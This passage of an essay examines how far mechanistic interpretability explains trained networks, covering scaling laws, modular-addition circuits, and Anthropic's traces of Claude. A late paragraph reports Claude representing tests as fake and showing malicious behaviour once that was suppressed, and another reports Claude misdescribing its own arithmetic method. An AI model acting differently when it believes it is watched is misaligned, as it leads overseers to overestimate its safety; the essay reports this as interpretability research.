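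Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose a model has one weight w, its loss is ½(w − 3)², and its learning rate is 0.1. Each step depends on the weight that the previous step changed, so there is feedback, but the weight after n steps is exactly

wₙ = 3 + 0.9ⁿ(w₀ − 3)

Linear models with many weights have similar formulas. In a layered network, the weights also multiply one another and pass through activation functions, which makes the feedback hard to solve.

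The order of training examples can matter as well as their content. Bengio and others trained a network to classify shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it generalised depended on when they switched. Stein and Raidl also cite Koh and Liang, who flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images by altering one training image so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. Nobody could have foreseen this by looking at the images, but Koh and Liang found the alteration by calculating how a change to a training example would affect the trained network.

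Stein and Raidl say that removing these properties would fundamentally alter how networks learn, so some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". They suspect it might be unrealistic to try to reduce opacity except by building interpretable algorithms from the start.

This may be right about predicting exact weights, but it's less convincing about understanding. A double pendulum is always sensitive to its starting position, yet people have learned how fast prediction errors grow and what the pendulum can't do. Stein and Raidl suggest a similar approach to networks, looking for a coarser description that leaves out individual weights. If researchers find one, people will understand the network's training better, even though the network will be just as sensitive.

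### Prediction without understanding

People can also predict a system without understanding it. Chirimuuta thinks neuroscientists increasingly have to choose between prediction and understanding. For nearly three decades, they worked out which way an animal meant to move its arm by averaging the preferred directions of the recorded brain cells, with more weight for cells that fired more. This method assumes that a typical cell's firing follows a simple cosine curve and that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Researchers now believe both assumptions are false, but the method was easy to understand and worked surprisingly well. Later methods predict movements better but are harder to understand.

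Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that deep networks are hard to understand but deny that neuroscience faces a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. Chirimuuta's history doesn't seem to be enough to establish one. It shows that the best predictors became harder to understand, but neuroscientists who adopt a better predictor can keep the simple model and use each for what it does well.

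Scaling laws let people predict a neural network's loss without understanding what the network has learned. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the amount of computation used to train it, and researchers fit it to models they have already trained. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove was 1.00 for one model, 0.80 for a second trained with ten times the computation, and 0.64 for a third trained with ten times as much again. It falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase, so a fourth model trained with ten times the computation of the third should reach about 0.51.

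OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Forecasting a particular skill is harder, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to the answer to a multiplication problem, and the loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0 as a model learns to multiply. The average loss then falls by only 0.00003, which is too little to notice on the curve. Skills can also improve much more suddenly than the loss. If all 20 tokens of an answer must be right, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time gives a correct answer about 1% of the time. At 95% per token it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time.

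The evidence on whether specific skills can be predicted is mixed. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, but said that some abilities remained hard to forecast. One test asked whether a bet had been a good decision given the odds, whatever its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on particular tasks followed the expected trend closely only 39% of the time. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

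Even a scaling law that never failed would leave something to explain. *Understanding Physics* (2021) argues that people understand a process particularly deeply when they can explain it by what the system is made of, and it illustrates this with two accounts of entropy. Suppose a gas of N molecules expands to twice its volume at constant temperature. Rudolf Clausius defined the change in entropy as heat divided by temperature for a slow, reversible version of the process, which gives Nk ln 2, where k is a constant. Ludwig Boltzmann counted the ways to arrange the molecules. Each molecule has twice as many places to be, so there are 2ᴺ times as many arrangements, and entropy increases by k ln(2ᴺ), which is also Nk ln 2.

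The two numbers are the same, but Boltzmann's account also explains why the gas doesn't shrink back. With only 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all in the original half at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰. A scaling law explains less than Clausius's account does, because his follows from general laws of heat, while a scaling law is a curve that happened to fit. A company can use it to work out how much computing power to buy for a given loss, but it doesn't explain why that much is needed.

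## What reverse engineering adds to knowing the mechanism

A scaling law predicts how low a network's loss will be, but it doesn't describe what the network does to get there. Some researchers try to work out the algorithm a trained network has learned by studying its weights and activity. If having the mechanism already amounts to understanding the network, as Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel argue, this reverse engineering can't teach anyone much. We can test this by asking what each success let people predict or change that they couldn't from the weights alone.

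### Addition on a dial

The most complete example is a network that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had about 225,000 weights and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

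Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. With modulus 7, for example, 3 becomes three sevenths of a turn and 5 becomes five sevenths. Together they make eight sevenths, which points in the same direction as one seventh. The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(2π(8 − c)/7), which is highest when c is 1, the correct answer.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
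|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 3 + 5 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The network represents each angle x by its cosine and sine, and it combines two angles with the school identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

A single dial with 113 positions barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the runner-up, which scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 positions on the first dial, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. An answer that nearly lines up on one dial is usually far off on some of the others. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

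To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation. Its output scores can be written as a sum of 12,769 waves, only 40 of which belong to the five dials. Deleting all the others reduced the loss by 70%, while deleting the waves of any single dial raised it considerably. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. When they removed only the ten directions in the hidden units' activity that carry the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

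Knowing the algorithm didn't help anyone predict the network's individual outputs, because the network adds almost perfectly and anyone who knew its task could already predict them. It did help people predict what would happen if they damaged the network, which they couldn't have worked out from the task alone. A network that had memorized all 12,769 answers would have the same outputs, but there would be no reason to expect it to keep working after losing nearly all its waves.

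The weights determine all this, but someone who has them must still work it out, just as someone who knows the axioms of geometry must still derive Pythagoras's theorem. The explanation in terms of dials also passes Lillicrap and Kording's demanding test, because a programmer could now write the adder without training a network.

The discovery also helped explain how the network learned. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier versions of the network, deleted the five dials and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss began to rise after about 1,400 passes, so the network was starting to rely on the dials long before its accuracy on new pairs improved. The jump in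 accuracy came after weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, had begun to remove the memorized answers. However, Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to learn which dials to look for, and they could not predict when a jump would happen.

### The clock and the pizza

A network can also do modular addition without adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two networks they had trained to add modulo 59, both of which got every sum right. One was a standard one-layer transformer, which used the method above, the "Clock". The other used a method they called the "Pizza". In that network, they had held constant the attention mechanism, which sets how much each input counts in a transformer, so that both numbers always counted equally.

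The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. This works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

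With modulus 7, the Pizza score for the right answer is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(π(a − b)/7)|. All of these pairs add up to 1:

| Pair | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Someone who knows which method a network uses can predict where it will go wrong if it loses some of its dials. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a Pizza network and a Clock network that had given the same answers to every question before losing any dials. With only one dial left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between the two numbers being added. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three dials each, the Pizza network got 91.4% of sums right and the Clock network got 100%.

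The comparison also shows that a wrong explanation can fit well. With one dial left, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's output scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75%, so a researcher who had considered only the Clock might have been fairly satisfied with it.

The target function was the same for both networks, so knowing it would not have been enough to tell which method either one used. The recipe seems to narrow down the learned algorithm without fully determining it. Zhong and colleagues found that the choice between Clock and Pizza depended mostly on attention strength and network width, which are both part of the recipe. But they also report different algorithms from different random starting weights, which the recipe leaves to chance.

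Only about 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks clearly arranged the numbers in circles. Other networks arranged them along lines or twisted curves, and the researchers left the methods these networks used for later work. Only 6% of the four-layer networks had circles. So even for a task this small, the two algorithms that people had worked out covered a minority of the networks that could do it.

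Other researchers have looked for what such networks have in common. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a network with a different architecture uses the method Nanda and colleagues found, and confirms this by altering the network's weights. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that a single, more abstract algorithm underlies the various circuits. If so, Clock and Pizza are versions of the same algorithm, and whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

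### A kernel machine that learns to add

Researchers have done something comparable with kernel machines, though not with a plain SVM. A plain Gaussian machine has little chance at this task, and one can see why before training it. The input has one coordinate for each possible first number and one for each possible second number. The two coordinates that match the given pair are set to 1 and the rest to 0. The squared distance between two different pairs is 2 if they share a number in the same position and 4 otherwise. For a pair that was not in the training data, the score for any answer is therefore a constant plus one amount that depends only on the first number and another that depends only on the second. A single logistic unit computes a score of the same form, and it can't solve even the password problem, which is addition modulo 2. The exclusive-or machine could solve that problem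 because all four cases were in its training data.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) gave kernel machines a way to learn features. In each round, the procedure fits a kernel machine exactly to the training data, finds which combinations of input coordinates affect the outputs most, and rescales the inputs to emphasize them. On addition modulo 61, the machine made no training errors in any round, but it got almost no new sums right for about eight rounds. Its accuracy on new sums then rose sharply to 100%.

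The features also had a recognizable pattern. The learned weight linking a first number to a second came to depend only on how far one is from the other around the dial, or in some cases on their sum. These weights form diagonal stripes when laid out in a grid. Neural networks trained on the same tasks developed the same stripes.

Mallinar and colleagues used this knowledge to help other models learn modular addition. When they transformed the inputs with random stripes, a standard Gaussian machine learned the task without having to learn any features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% accuracy on new sums within several hundred passes when given the transformed inputs, but had not done so after 3,000 passes with ordinary inputs.

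Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable stripes carries out the same multiplication of waves that Nanda and colleagues had found. The proof covers a machine built for the purpose, which has separate features for each answer and is trained on every possible pair, so it supports the account of the machine they trained but doesn't establish it.

Nobody seems to have reverse engineered a plain SVM in this way, and there would be less to find, because its formula already gives the procedure. The kernel machine that succeeded had learned its features, and researchers had to examine it afterwards to find out what they were. This suggests that whether there is an algorithm to discover depends on whether the model learns features, rather than on the type of model.

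### Addition in language models

Findings about a network trained only to add may not hold for one trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) asked three language models with six to eight billion parameters to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which they examined most closely, got 80.5% of the sums right, and Llama 3.1 got 98%.

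These models seem to use dials too. Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe the internal activity for a number quite well using the number's position on a line and on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. To test the description, they gave GPT-J one problem, replaced its activity for the first number with the activity from another problem, and measured how much the score for the other problem's answer rose. The real activity raised it by 8.34 points. Activity calculated from the line and dials, using only nine terms, raised it by 7.21, while activity calculated from a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09.

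The dials explain an odd pattern in GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numbers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common in sums that require carrying, which suggests that the model was not forgetting to carry, as people who make this mistake often do. Suppose the model scores each answer by adding up how closely it lines up with the right answer on the four dials. If the right answer is 59, then 59 scores 4. The answer 49 lines up exactly on the three faster dials and is only a tenth of a turn off on the slowest, so it scores 3.81. The answer 58 is closer to 59 but scores only 1.12. Anyone could have counted the errors without looking inside the model, but a count would not have ruled out carrying or explained why an error of 10 was more likely than an error of 1.

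Kantamneni and Tegmark's account is incomplete because they could not isolate how the model combines the angles, though they know roughly which layers combine the two numbers and which read off the answer. When they calculated the activity of the most important units from their formulas, they recovered about 75% of the performance. The fit was weaker for Llama 3.1, which may also use other methods. For multiplying by 1.5, the line and dials recovered only 5.16 points out of 7.86 in GPT-J. They also mention that Nikankin and others, who studied similar models, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a definite algorithm.

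### What Claude does and how it describes it

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes features that work like entries in a table of last digits. When the model adds 36 and 59, one of these features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the rough size of the sum, and together they give 95. The same last-digit features are active when the model works out the year for a citation or fills in a spreadsheet, which would be hard to guess from its answers to arithmetic questions.

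*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about this work, reports that when people ask Claude how it got 95, it describes a different method, the one taught in schools, in which one adds the last digits and carries the 1. Asking the model therefore doesn't reveal its method. This isn't very surprising, since the training text presumably contains many explanations of how to carry.

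A trace can also show which of two explanations of an output is right. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses another of Anthropic's cases, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. The model was most likely to name "visual disturbances" as the next symptom. It could have chosen those words because they often appear near the other symptoms, or because it had first inferred a diagnosis. The trace showed that the details of the case activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, along with features for rival diagnoses such as gallbladder disease. The preeclampsia feature then activated features for symptoms that would confirm that diagnosis. A patient whom a network had rated as low-risk would want this kind of explanation of the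 rating.

Anthropic's traces cover only part of what the model does, though. To make a trace, researchers replace some of the model's units with more readable features, and this substitute produces the same output as the original model only about half the time. The 2025 traces also leave out how the attention mechanism selects earlier words. The account of the pregnant woman's case may well be right, but it describes one prompt, and the model could use the more superficial route on another.

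### Reading words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something more general in newer versions of Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later, on average over a thousand texts. They could then look for these patterns while the model did other tasks. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the pattern for "nine" appeared in the middle layers and the pattern for "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither word.

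They could also change the model's answers by replacing these patterns. When they asked it to think of a sport, the pattern for "soccer" appeared, and it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby".

To see how much depends on these patterns, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's activity for various concepts into a part made up of word patterns and a remainder. The word-pattern part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the activity. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength had that result in 5% of trials.

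The share of a model's activity that people can read is a poor measure of how much of its behavior they can explain, because a small part of the activity can largely determine what the model reports. But this result doesn't extend to everything the model does. When researchers suppressed the word patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and struggled only with more complex reasoning. The patterns also give only intermediate results, without showing how the model gets from nine to seven.

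Such results can still matter for safety. In some tests of Claude's behavior, its internal activity included the patterns for "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that it was representing the situation as a test. Removing these patterns sometimes brought out malicious behavior that the test would otherwise have missed, so a company that relied only on the model's outputs would have overestimated its safety.

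Many combinations of words' patterns can add up to the same activity, because the vocabulary has more words than the activity has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues look for a combination that uses only a few. Their method finds only concepts that the vocabulary covers with a single token, and it produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Outsiders can't fully check the results because Claude's weights aren't public, but *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

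### Whether the rest can be worked out

These cases are good evidence that finding a learned algorithm adds something to having the weights, but weaker evidence that people will find one for everything a large model does. Researchers chose modular addition because they already knew what a good solution would look like, and the task has a short description however the network performs it. Lillicrap and Kording's doubts were about networks that play Go or recognize balloons, and explaining an adder whose 225,000 weights reduce to five dials doesn't resolve those doubts.

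The amount of work is another obstacle. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits to do much harder tasks. They think researchers will need to automate the work. Automation may reduce the labor, but a program that searches for explanations can also return one that fits without being correct, as the Clock formula partly fitted the Pizza network.

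A close fit can mislead researchers about how a model works. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a straight line that accounted for 99.7% of the variation in GPT-J's internal representation of the numbers from 0 to 99. But when they used the line to add, for sums below 100, they got fewer than 20% of the answers right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right. The remaining 0.3% of the variation was enough to put most of the answers off by at least one, so the close fit was not enough to show that GPT-J adds by moving along the line.
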